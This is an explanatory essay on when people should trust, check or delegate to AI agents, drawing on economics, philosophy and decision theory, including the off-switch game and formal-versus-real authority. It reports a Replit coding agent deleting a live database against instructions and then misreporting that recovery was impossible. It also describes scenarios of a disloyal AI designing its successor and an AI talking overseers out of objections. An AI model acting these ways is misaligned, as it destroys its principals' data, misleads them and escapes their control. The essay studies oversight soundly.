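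Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguished controls by purpose. "Pushing or influencing" control is meant to prevent a mistake or violation, while "safety, correction, or adjustment" control is meant to prevent failure or damage after one has occurred. In the shop, blocking any merge that fails a test is preventive, while an alarm that restores yesterday's code when payments start to fail limits the damage. The alarm works even if the agent behaves no better, so the shop can delegate more without having a higher opinion of the agent.

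*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) connects control with autonomy. A principal who delegates a task can check it, have the agent check it, have a third party check it, or leave it unchecked. Only the last option corresponds to trust without monitoring. According to the paper, some human supervision is also necessary for reasons other than trust, because knowledge and goals are spread across the people and systems involved. For example, an engineer may read the agent's changes because she knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the shop is about to drop a payment provider.

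How much autonomy an agent receives depends partly on how the principal words the task. In closed delegation, the principal specifies the steps, as in "rename this function in these six files". In open delegation, the principal names only a result, such as a faster checkout page, and the agent decides how to achieve it. An agent with open instructions may also help in ways nobody requested. Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help range from doing exactly what the principal asked, through doing more or using a different plan, to dropping the task to serve an interest the principal had overlooked. They saw a trade-off, since a more intelligent and autonomous agent follows instructions less literally and is more likely to return something unexpected. By that reasoning, a principal could want to check an agent more closely because it had become more capable.

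Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, described how an agent's autonomy changes. It depends on how open and how strong the delegation is, whether the agent may start renegotiating the task, and how much and what kind of control there is. Both the principal and the agent can widen or narrow this autonomy. The principal does so after a crisis of trust, and the agent does so when it disagrees with the trust it has received, for instance because it has less confidence in itself than the principal does. A code agent that cannot reproduce a payment fault might therefore return the job to an engineer. Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022), in *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, applied the idea to a robot that learns how far to trust its own predictions about its user. They designed their experiment to show that such a robot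 can keep users satisfied even as its predictions get worse.

This theory fits how people run delegated work better than the view that trust and checking exclude each other. But it allows control to raise trust, lower it or replace it, so no single observation could count against the theory until someone specifies when each effect should occur.

### Trust and control between people

Management researchers have long disputed whether trust and control are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, an organisation that trusts its partners can save money on monitoring them. One study of work teams found that members who trusted each other more monitored each other less. If they are complements, control helps trust to grow, because clear rules and measurements give people a track record by which to judge one another. *Trust and Control Interrelations*, a review of the dispute by Costa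 and Bijlsma-Frankema, found no consistent evidence that trust and formal control substitute for each other.

The management scholars Das and Teng suggested that the effect of control on trust depends on the type of control. In their view, formal control, which relies on strict rules and targets, undermines trust because it stops people from deciding what works best, while social control, which relies on shared goals and norms, strengthens trust. A study of long-term supply agreements between Turkish pharmacies and drug warehouses supported both claims.

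Another answer depends on whose trust is at issue. Ferrin, Bligh and Kohles argued that a person's own trust and own monitoring substitute for each other, while being monitored by someone else can raise or lower one's trust in them. In one study that Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema cite, subordinates trusted their managers more when the managers monitored them more. That result concerns the monitored party's trust in the monitor, so it is little evidence about an engineer's trust in a code agent. Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema also cite a more relevant idea, that monitoring makes managers more willing to take the risk of delegating.

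The best-known experiment on how people respond to control was published by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired students in a game. One student, the agent, had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the other, the principal, received two points for each. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum contribution of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version, or leave the agent free. A purely selfish agent would give the minimum if there was one and nothing otherwise, so the principal would always earn more points by imposing it.

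Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Those who reacted badly tended to say they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum. Agents then gave more than those whose principals had chosen the same minimum. The harm therefore seems to have come mainly from the principal's decision and what it implied about the agent, and much less from the restriction itself.

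This effect probably would not occur with a machine. Ordinary software does not interpret a permission setting as a sign of distrust. Language models have learned from human writing, though, so one might conceivably work differently when its instructions express suspicion. A company could test this by giving an agent the same tasks and permissions under instructions that differ only in tone.

Other effects do not depend on the psychology of whoever is being checked. A minimum standard rules out the worst results whether a student or a program is doing the work, and imposing it has fewer drawbacks if the program does not resent it. Das and Teng's point about rules also partly applies, because an agent barred from editing a shared file cannot make the best fix if it requires changing that file. A company that checks an AI system is often checking people too. If it requires a second signature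 on changes that an engineer has already approved, the engineer may feel distrusted and read the next change less carefully.

The experiment also has less to do with oversight than its title suggests. Falk and Kosfeld's principals limited the agent's autonomy by removing some options before the agent acted. They did not inspect anything or correct it afterwards, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about audits, even audits of people.

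### Whether anyone can trust an AI system at all

All of this assumes that people can trust an AI system. *In AI We Trust*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Mark Ryan, argued that they can't. Rational accounts of trust define it as predicting that someone will do as expected. AI systems can meet that condition, but Ryan argued that it describes reliance rather than trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have certain feelings or motives, and normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible. AI systems meet neither requirement. Ryan also worried that calling AI trustworthy would divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

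The argument draws on Baier's test for telling trust from reliance. In Nguyen's version of her example, a lecturer notices that a colleague walks past the door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as a signal to go to class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed but has no complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer could feel betrayed. Baier took the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust, and only people can betray.

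Nguyen accepted the test but denied that only people can pass it. Climbers talk of trusting a rope and earthquake survivors of no longer trusting the ground, and both describe something sharper than disappointment. He argued that people make the things they trust part of their own agency, and so feel betrayed by them much as they do by a failing memory. He answered the objection that anger at a broken phone is really anger at its maker by arguing that developers do not fully understand the machine-learning systems they build, and that a climber with an old rope has to judge the rope and its history, whatever its maker intended.

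Nguyen and Ryan disagree less than it seems. Nguyen did not claim that objects deserve moral blame, and he offered the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in people. Ryan could accept nearly all of this and call the attitude something other than trust. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) challenged the argument's starting point. She denied that trust is reliance with goodwill or commitment added, and described a basic trust in people, objects and surroundings that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. If she is right, a test for trust should not start from betrayal.

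Viehoff (2023) observed that people also speak of trusting Google Maps or a vacuum robot, but for the question of checking, this usage matters less than what would follow if Ryan were right. One reason not to monitor people is respect for them, but an engineer who read every line of a code agent's work would show the agent no disrespect, and the agent would have no commitment that she ought to take on faith. She would only have to weigh the time and attention that checking takes against the faults she expects to find. Ryan's objection therefore removes much of the case that a good relationship with an AI system requires leaving it unchecked. His concern about responsibility supports more checking, because people who remain answerable for a system's actions need to know what it has done.

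### How the definition decides the answer

Whether trust and oversight can rise together depends heavily on the definition of trust.

| What "trust" means | Can trust and checking rise together? |
|---|---|
| Doing without checks | No |
| An intensity that falls as monitoring costs rise | Only if the system also comes to seem more reliable |
| A disposition not to question the system | Hardly, for one person at one time; yes, if someone else checks or checks are occasional |
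| An expectation formed before monitoring | Yes |
| Confidence in the system's own competence and willingness | Yes, if the checks improve its work or reveal a good record |
| Confidence in the system together with its controls | Yes, and adding checks is one way to raise it |

Under the first definition, a researcher needs no data to show that trust falls as oversight rises, because the definition guarantees it, just as H = 1 − A guarantees that human involvement falls as autonomy rises. The definition also implies that the security managers who trust AI only because they can check its work do not trust it, and that survey respondents who report high trust in an AI system but still verify its output are contradicting themselves.

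Defining trust as a willingness to depend on the system under risk avoids this problem, because someone can be willing to depend on an agent and still check it. But the definition leaves an ambiguity, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory shows. When an engineer says that she trusts the code agent with payments, she may mean the agent alone, or the agent together with the tests and the rollback. A researcher can separate the two by asking whether she would let the agent merge a change under the present checks, and whether she would still do so if nobody could review or undo it. If the shop adds an alarm and only her first answer changes, she has become more willing to delegate but doesn't trust the agent itself any more than before.

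## When it is rational to let an AI system decide unchecked

An engineer trusts the code agent itself if she would let it merge a change that nobody could review or undo. Whether she should let it is a question for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a principal should make a decision herself and when she should hand it to an AI system and accept the result. The answer depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, which is the set of problems and actions open to it.

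### Total trust

Suppose that the system wants exactly what the principal wants and faces the same problems, but has different beliefs, and that she doesn't know what those beliefs are. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the money a change will earn. Write E(X) for the system's estimate of X and Eπ for the principal's own estimate. She totally trusts the system if, for every X and every threshold t,

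Eπ[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

The vertical bar means "given that". If she learned only that the system's estimate was at least t, her own estimate would also be at least t. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proved that this condition is equivalent to being willing to delegate every decision. For any decision, a principal who totally trusts the system expects to do at least as well by letting it decide as by relying on her own present opinions. If she doesn't totally trust it, there is some decision she would do better to keep.

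Herrmann and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world, which could be two causes of a failure at the online shop's checkout. The engineer thinks the payment code and the database equally likely to be at fault. The agent will give the true cause a probability of 80% if it is the payment code and 90% if it is the database. The right repair gains 1 and the wrong one loses 1, so the engineer's own guess has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The agent picks the cause it considers more likely, which is the true one in both cases, so delegating has an expected value of 1. The engineer also totally trusts the agent, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both cases.

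Real systems will seldom meet this standard, because a little overconfidence is enough to violate it. Suppose that when the code agent is at least 95% sure that a change is safe, the company expects only 90% of such changes to be safe. Suppose also that one type of change earns $1,000 if it is safe and costs $19,000 if it isn't. An agent that maximises expected earnings will merge such a change whenever it is at least 95% sure. The company should expect to lose an average of $1,000 per merge, so it would do better never to make changes of this type.

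Total trust doesn't make checking worthless, however. Dorst and colleagues compared delegating with deciding alone, but a principal can also read the system's advice before she decides. Suppose the only available repair is to the payment code, and it gains 1 if the payment code is at fault but loses 5 if the database is. Even when the payment code is at fault, the agent is only 80% sure, so it calculates the repair's expected value as 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 and leaves the code alone. An engineer can totally trust the agent and still choose to make the repair when she sees the 80%, because she believes that the agent gives this figure only when the payment code is at fault.

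### When the system's values differ

If the system's values may also differ from the principal's, delegating every problem requires near-perfect alignment. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should be willing to delegate every problem only if she would agree with the system's choices once she knew what it believed and valued. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one action to another, the system must prefer that action too.

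The proof relies on the fact that, for any two actions the principal and the system would rank differently, there is a problem in which those are the only options. The system will choose the one she likes less, so she should have kept that decision. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind this step in an extended version of the paper with the same title. One is that the range of possible actions is rich enough to include such two-option problems. The proof also assumes that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values. The first assumption is reasonable for a principal who is handing over every decision, but a code agent that only maintains a shop will never meet most of those problems.

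Limiting the range of problems makes delegation much easier to justify. In another of their examples, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a bet that costs x dollars and pays $1 if it rains. The system will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. She considers it so underconfident that she will be sure of rain if it forecasts 60% and sure of a dry day if it forecasts 40%. If the bet costs $0.90 and the forecast is 60%, the system will refuse a bet that she would want to take. Yet she never does worse by letting it decide than by using her own 50%. At prices between $0.40 and $0.60 it bets only when it will rain, and at any other price it does what she would have done.

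Delegation can also be rational when values clearly differ, if the system knows sufficiently more than the principal. Herrmann and colleagues imagine that Alice can decide whether to open a box and receive or pay the amount inside, or she can let Bob decide for her after he learns one amount that isn't in it. Each listed amount is equally likely to be in the box. For the first box in the table below, Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 or Alice's minus 3, with equal probability. For the second, he judges gains and losses by their square roots, so a loss of 400 bothers him only twice as much as a gain of 100 pleases him. The table gives Alice's average payoff.

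| Possible amounts in the box | Alice decides | Bob decides, with Alice's values | Bob decides, with his own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −400, 25, 100, 225 | 0 | 29.17 | 22.92 |

Bob's information about the first box is worth only 0.33 to Alice, and his different values cost her 0.41, so she should decide for herself. His information about the second box is worth 29.17 and his values cost her 6.25, so she should delegate. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate the second box even if Bob charges $50. But by the payoffs in their appendix, she would then lose about $2 on average, which she could avoid by leaving the box shut.

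### Reach

The system may also face different problems from those the principal would face. To isolate this effect, Herrmann and colleagues give Alice and Bob the same beliefs and values but let Bob open five boxes while Alice can open only three. His two extra boxes contain only gains. Alice's average payoff per box is 0.67 if she decides and 1.9 if Bob does, although he reasons no better than she does. In the shop, an agent that works all night can fix faults that no engineer would have time to look at.

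A principal could benefit from using even a hostile agent if the agent's worst option were better for her than her own best option. A company can make an agent's worst option less harmful by removing the dangerous ones, for example by letting it edit only a copy of the shop's code. Access to more options can also make delegation much worse. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, recount how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions that restricted changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An agent without permission to delete the database could have made the same error of judgement without doing that damage.

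### The Bayesian assumption

Herrmann and colleagues assume that the principal and the system are both Bayesian, meaning that each assigns probabilities to everything that matters, updates them on evidence and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They accept that this assumption rarely holds, particularly for neural networks, whose preferences can be inconsistent or vary with context, but defend it as a benchmark for rational delegation. They also argue that if handing everything over to a transparent and rational system is hard to justify, handing everything over to an opaque one must be harder to justify.

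The argument from transparent to opaque systems supports Herrmann and colleagues' warning against delegating everything better than it supports limited delegation. A principal who delegates one kind of task has to predict what the system will do with it. If the system has stable beliefs and values, the principal can infer a lot about its other choices from a modest number of observed ones. If the code agent's choices depend on how a customer words a bug report, the company can go only by the agent's record on similar tasks, which is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. The company could extend the agent's work by trial and error, but as Herrmann and colleagues note, this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

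### What a human check is worth

Most principals can also let the system propose an action and have a person approve or block it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version with a robot and a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the human if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. The robot aims to benefit the human but is uncertain about U.

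Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when such a robot has reason to leave its off switch working. Because its goal is the human's benefit, the same calculation tells a principal with the same beliefs what a check is worth to her. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The value of the check is then

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value with the check. The second is the highest expected value the principal can get without it, either by allowing the action or by ruling it out.

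Suppose the code agent proposes a change that has a 0.7 probability of being worth 10 to the shop and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20. If the agent merges it unchecked, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A perfect overseer would allow the change only if it is good, which raises the expected value to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The check is therefore worth 6, the expected damage it prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a free check by a rational human never has negative value, and that its value is positive whenever the action might be either good or bad.

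Overseers make mistakes, though. If the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the change is good or bad, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

With an error rate of 10%, the checked change is worth 5.7. At 50%, when the overseer does no better than a coin toss, it is worth only 0.5, less than the 1 the shop would get without a check. Even a free check is worthwhile only if 7 − 13e is greater than 1, so the error rate e must be below 6/13, or about 0.46. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the only passenger in a self-driving car is a toddler, who should not be given an off switch.

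The overseer's two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Let m be the share of bad changes that she allows and f the share of good ones that she blocks. Her check adds 6(1 − m) − 7f to the shop's average gain. If she misses half the bad changes but never blocks a good one, it adds 3. Approving everything adds nothing. Blocking everything subtracts 1, because the shop would have gained 1 on average by leaving the agent alone.

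Error rates may also fall as the stakes rise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume. In their model, the probability that the human allows an action of utility U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 10, the overseer would block 27% of the good changes and allow 12% of the bad ones, for an expected value of 4.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises this model of error as typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of human mistakes. In practice the pattern is hard to know, partly because overseers' confidence is a poor guide to it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants were about equally confident on every task, although their success at spotting defects varied substantially.

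### How trust changes the value of a check

In the off-switch game, the value of a check first rises and then falls as the principal becomes more confident in the system. The next table keeps the payoffs at 10 and −20 and varies the probability that the change is good.

| Probability that the change is good | Best value without a check | Value added by a perfect check | Error rate below which a free check pays |
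|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 (rule it out) | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0 (rule it out) | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 1 (let it happen) | 6 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 7 (let it happen) | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (let it happen) | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Without a check, the company would reject the agent's changes when it has little confidence in the agent and accept them when it has a lot. Checking helps it find good changes in the first case and catch bad ones in the second. A check is most useful at a probability of two-thirds, where the company would be indifferent between accepting and rejecting the changes unchecked. The company therefore has more reason to check when its confidence rises from 30% to 70%, and less when it rises from 70% to 99%.

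A highly reliable agent needs a highly reliable overseer. When 99% of changes are good, an engineer who gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time does more harm than good, because she blocks far more good changes than bad ones. This assumes that her verdict is final. If she can ask a colleague to recheck a change before she blocks it, her false alarms do less harm. It also assumes that her verdict determines what happens, which a formal right to veto does not guarantee.

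### The cost of checking

Checks also take time. If a check costs c, the change with a 70% chance of being good is worth checking only if 6 − 13e exceeds c. An engineer who is wrong 20% of the time adds 3.4, so the company should pay for her review if it costs less than that. If the stakes were ten times higher, the same review would be worth 34 and might take no longer.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) splits the burden of oversight into two parts, the agent's request and the human's review. In this version, the agent and the human each know something that the other doesn't. If the agent asks only about doubtful proposals, the human can treat a request as a sign of doubt. If it asks about everything, the human loses that information and may shut down good proposals along with bad ones. Extra requests can therefore make oversight less accurate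 as well as more burdensome.

For an agent that takes thousands of similar actions, the company has to choose what share of them to leave unreviewed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as

c(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

Here a is the unreviewed share of actions, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best policy is to review everything if h is greater than c and nothing otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. With c = 3, h = 1 and β = 2, reviewing everything or nothing costs 3 per action, but reviewing half costs 2.5.

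The formula assumes that a review prevents all the harm. If reviewers prevent only a share d of it and β is zero, reviewing is worthwhile only when d × h exceeds c. A company with inattentive reviewers might be right to review nothing, though it would probably do better to improve the reviews or give the agent less to do.

The best amount of checking can also change within a single session. A coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading results of that edit can make its next diagnosis wrong too. Yan and colleagues tested whether errors cluster, using 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark with competing objectives. In both datasets, including recent errors in a model improved its predictions of later ones. Yan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the coding sessions held back for testing contained only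 52 errors. If the pattern is real, an error is a reason to start checking. Suppose an error lowers the probability that the agent's next change is good from 0.95 to 0.7. The value of a perfect check then rises from 1 to 6, so a check that costs 2 becomes worthwhile.

Yan and colleagues also trained a program to decide when a human should take control, how much to check and when to hand control back. In simulations, the program did better than leaving either the human or the AI system in charge throughout. But Yan and colleagues assumed that checking reduces the spread of errors and that the human notices errors promptly. Both assumptions favour switching control in response to errors.

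### Whose costs count

The person who decides whether to check an AI system's work may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI system and how hard to check its output. In their main example, the worker does a task correctly 75% of the time and the system 65% of the time. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure is worth −6. Suppose doing the task himself takes effort worth 2.5, using the system takes no effort, and he is too poor at spotting its errors for checking to be worthwhile. Delegating unchecked lowers his chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.1 × (8 + 6) = 1.4, but saves him effort worth 2.5, so he is 1.1 better off.

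His employer has more to lose. It gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears only 30% of the cost of his effort. When he doesn't check, it loses 2.6 from the extra failures and saves 0.75 on effort, so it is 1.85 worse off. The worker is still right not to check, given his own costs and benefits, and he has not overestimated the system or become complacent.

Small differences in skill at spotting the system's errors can also produce large differences in behaviour. In the same example, a faster worker, whose effort on the task costs only 1, should do it by hand if his skill is low. Above a certain skill level, he should delegate every such task and check hard enough to catch about a third of the errors. Two workers on either side of that level could have identical beliefs about the system's reliability and almost identical skill, but only one of them would use it.

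In the off-switch game, the robot has the human's goals, so their interests don't conflict. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extended the game to repeated interactions. They proved that, under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, giving the agent more autonomy cannot harm the human if it benefits the agent.

The right amount of oversight therefore depends on the overseer's accuracy and the cost of checking as well as on trust. Suppose two companies use the same code agent, and each believes that 70% of its changes are good. A good change is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and a review costs 1. The first company's engineers are wrong 10% of the time, so a review adds 4.7 before its cost and the company should check every change. The second company's engineers are wrong 40% of the time, so a review adds only 0.8 and the company should not pay for it. A researcher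 who inferred trust from how little each company checks would wrongly conclude that the second trusts the agent more, when it only has less accurate reviewers.

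## Who holds authority and who actually decides

If a code agent needs an engineer's approval for every change to the payment code, but she doesn't understand the changes well enough to object to any of them, the agent decides in practice what goes into the code. Autonomy covers only what the system has permission to do. Who determines the outcome, who could do harm and who has to answer for it are separate matters, and each can change while the permissions stay the same.

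### Formal and real authority

Long before AI agents existed, economists studied how the people who hold authority in a company can differ from those who actually decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

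In their model, a principal and a subordinate are looking for a project to carry out. She would earn B from the project that suits her best. He would gain b from the one that suits him best, perhaps because it helps his career or takes less work. Their interests overlap, so his favourite project is worth αB to her on average and hers is worth βb to him, where α and β are above 0 and at most 1. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and he does with probability e. Either can raise that probability by working harder, at a cost of gP(E) to her and gA(e) to him. If she has formal authority, their payoffs are

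uP = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − gP(E)

uA = E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − gA(e)

When the principal is informed, she chooses her own favourite project. When only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because it benefits her on average and a project picked blindly could be disastrous. When neither is informed, they do nothing. If the principal is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, even though the principal could always overrule him.

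His effort makes a difference only when she is uninformed, because otherwise she does what she wanted anyway. He therefore works until

(1 − E)·b = gA′(e)

where gA′(e) is the cost of slightly more effort, which rises the harder he works. If the principal investigates more, E rises, the left side shrinks and he makes less effort. Giving him formal authority has the opposite effect. He works harder because she can no longer overrule him, but she loses control over which project he picks.

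In this model, monitoring means that the principal does her own research before she decides, so it is closer to approval than to watching someone work. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and closer checking makes people behave better.

### When the subordinate is a machine

The loss of initiative depends on a subordinate who dislikes effort and wants his own proposal to win. The code agent has no effort cost, and the shop pays to run it and decides how long it searches. The table below compares the two cases when B = 10 and α = 0.8. The human subordinate has b = 0.9 and an effort cost of e²/2, so his chance of being informed is 0.9 × (1 − E), while the code agent's stays at 0.9. The numbers are illustrative, and the payoffs leave out the principal's own costs.

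| Principal's chance of being informed | Human subordinate's chance of being informed | Her payoff with the human | Her payoff with the code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 8.3 | 9.4 |

With the human, the principal does worse by informing herself 20% or 50% of the time than by never doing so, even if her research is free, but with the code agent, more research always raises her payoff before costs. Aghion and Tirole also showed that it is best for a firm to give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much, and subordinates who know this show more initiative. An overloaded engineer also loses control of the code agent, but the agent doesn't show more initiative as a result.

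The principal's side of the model applies much better to machines. The principal investigates until (1 − α·e)·B = gP′(E), so she investigates less when her subordinate is better informed or has interests closer to hers. With α = 0.8 and e = 0.9, being informed is worth 2.8 more to her than relying on the subordinate. If a new version of the code agent raised both figures to 0.95, that advantage would fall to about 1. The engineer would then have good reason to read less, and the agent would gain real authority over the payment code even though its permissions hadn't changed. Urgency has a similar effect, because a principal with little time is more likely to approve a proposal she hasn't investigated.

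*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. In this model, the person is the one who needs encouragement to make an effort. If the principal wants the person to keep learning about the options, she is more likely to leave the decision to them, and she may invest less in making the AI system reliable. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) about this work compared the danger of people making less effort to people falling asleep at the wheel. The result is theoretical, but it gives a company a reason to limit an AI agent's authority even when the agent would make better choices than the company's staff.

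A sufficiently strategic AI system might pose some of the same problems as a human subordinate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate withholds information that would help his superior investigate unless β is greater than e, meaning that he expects more from her choice than from getting his own way. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the model to AI and suggests that a strategic system's willingness to share information could likewise depend on what it believes the human knows. The paper calls these implications speculative. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they may still be misaligned with their users. The code agent's α is therefore probably below 1 because of flaws in its training or instructions rather than a hidden agenda.

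Whoever writes those instructions also has real authority. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an agent with no ambition is a perfect instrument for the people who set its objective, its permitted actions and the data it uses to judge its own authority. If a manager at the shop tells the agent always to prefer the smallest change that passes the tests, that instruction will shape hundreds of changes, and the engineers who approve them may never have seen it. The agent's own influence can be just as hard to see. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep the final sign-off.

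Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggested using questionnaires, examining whom the decisions benefit, and counting how often the principal overrules the subordinate. They warned that the count needs correcting, because subordinates don't make proposals they expect the principal to reject. If engineers reject only 1% of the code agent's changes, the changes may be good, the engineers may be approving them unread, or the agent may have learned from earlier rejections what these engineers will accept.

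A company can keep some real authority without approving anything in advance. In what Aghion and Tirole called contingent delegation, the subordinate acts alone, and the principal reverses the decision later only if it has turned out badly enough to justify the cost of reversing it. This works better for a code change that the company can quickly undo than for one that has already sent out refunds.

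### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the AI Futures Project, makes a related distinction between trust-handoffs and decision-handoffs. In a trust-handoff, people put an AI system in a position where it could seriously harm them, and rely on it not to. In a decision-handoff, the system makes the decisions in practice, whether or not a human formally approves them. A decision-handoff therefore gives the system real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense.

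The draft gives a small and a large example of each kind of handoff. A programmer who has Claude Code write most of a codebase has made a small trust-handoff, because the model could probably have hidden security flaws that the programmer wouldn't notice. A programmer who states only a general goal and accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds has made a small decision-handoff. The large examples come from the scenario *AI 2027*. In September 2027, a company has its AI system Agent-4 design and align its own successor, and if Agent-4 is disloyal, its descendants could end up controlling the world. In July 2028, in another branch of the scenario, an AI system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee could object but has stopped because the system has talked it out of every earlier objection.

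A decision-handoff can leave formal authority untouched. The draft compares the human to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. People might also hand off trust but keep the decisions, which the draft compares to a board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be honest and obedient, yet have such a different attitude to risk that the board would be wrong to appoint them. The AI Futures Project expects powerful people to hand off trust too early, while the risks are still high, and decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down.

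The word "trust" is misleading here, because a trust-handoff does not require anyone to trust the agent. If the online shop suspects its code agent but cannot detect a hidden flaw, it is just as exposed as a shop that trusts its agent completely. Exposure can also grow without anyone deciding to increase it. After a model upgrade, an agent may be able to hide a flaw that it could not have hidden before, even if its permissions and reviewers stay the same.

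Exposure also differs from the stakes of a particular decision. Correcting a misspelt word has very low stakes, but if the agent holds the password to the customer database while it does so, the shop's exposure is high.

One commenter on the draft called both terms slippery. A company's employees could destroy it if they all acted together, but it would be odd to say that its shareholders had handed off trust to them. The draft describes having different AI models watch one another as a form of trust-handoff in one place and as a possible way to avoid it in another. Because the boundary is so vague, someone who thinks trust-handoff is inevitable might not actually disagree with someone who thinks it should never happen. The commenter preferred to discuss how much oversight there is, how well designed the checks are, and how far power is concentrated in a single AI system.

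The draft's author replied that the comparison with human society was a good one and agreed that the concepts should be easier to measure, but denied that they were unfalsifiable. The author gave another reader a practical reason for the distinction. Someone accused of planning to hand everything over to AI can reply that humans will still make all the important decisions. A separate term for trust-handoff makes it clear that this reply doesn't address whether the AI systems could seize power.

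The objection is strongest for whole societies, where nobody can test what would happen if every AI system conspired. But an organization can estimate its exposure on a single task. The shop, for example, could have a colleague hide harmless flaws in a set of changes and count how many the reviewers find. This would underestimate its exposure if the agent is better at hiding flaws than the colleague.

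### Authority, autonomy and accountability as separate scales

Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, proposed replacing a single scale of autonomy with three, and revised the framework in March 2026. The three scales are decision authority (who decides), process autonomy (how far the system can work without human intervention) and accountability (who answers for the results). Many banks, for example, let AI systems look for fraud with considerable process autonomy but tightly restrict what the systems may decide. Engin attributes the autonomy to competition and the restrictions to regulation.

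Organisations can move in either direction along these scales. Several large online platforms let AI systems dominate content moderation, then brought back stronger human oversight after wrongly flagged posts damaged users' trust. Engin regards the three scales as independent in theory but often correlated in practice. Engin sees a warning sign when all three shift towards the AI system together, because an organisation that doesn't oversee each one separately may miss a mismatch between them.

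Engin also looks for thresholds, the points at which an organisation needs a different kind of governance and not just more of the same. There are four main ones, and the online shop could cross all of them:

- From verification to delegation: engineers stop checking every change and check a sample.
- From process to outcome: they stop relying on an understanding of how the agent works and rely on its results.
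- From information to authority: the agent stops advising on changes and starts deciding on them.
- From individual to collective: the shop depends on several agents whose interactions nobody designed.

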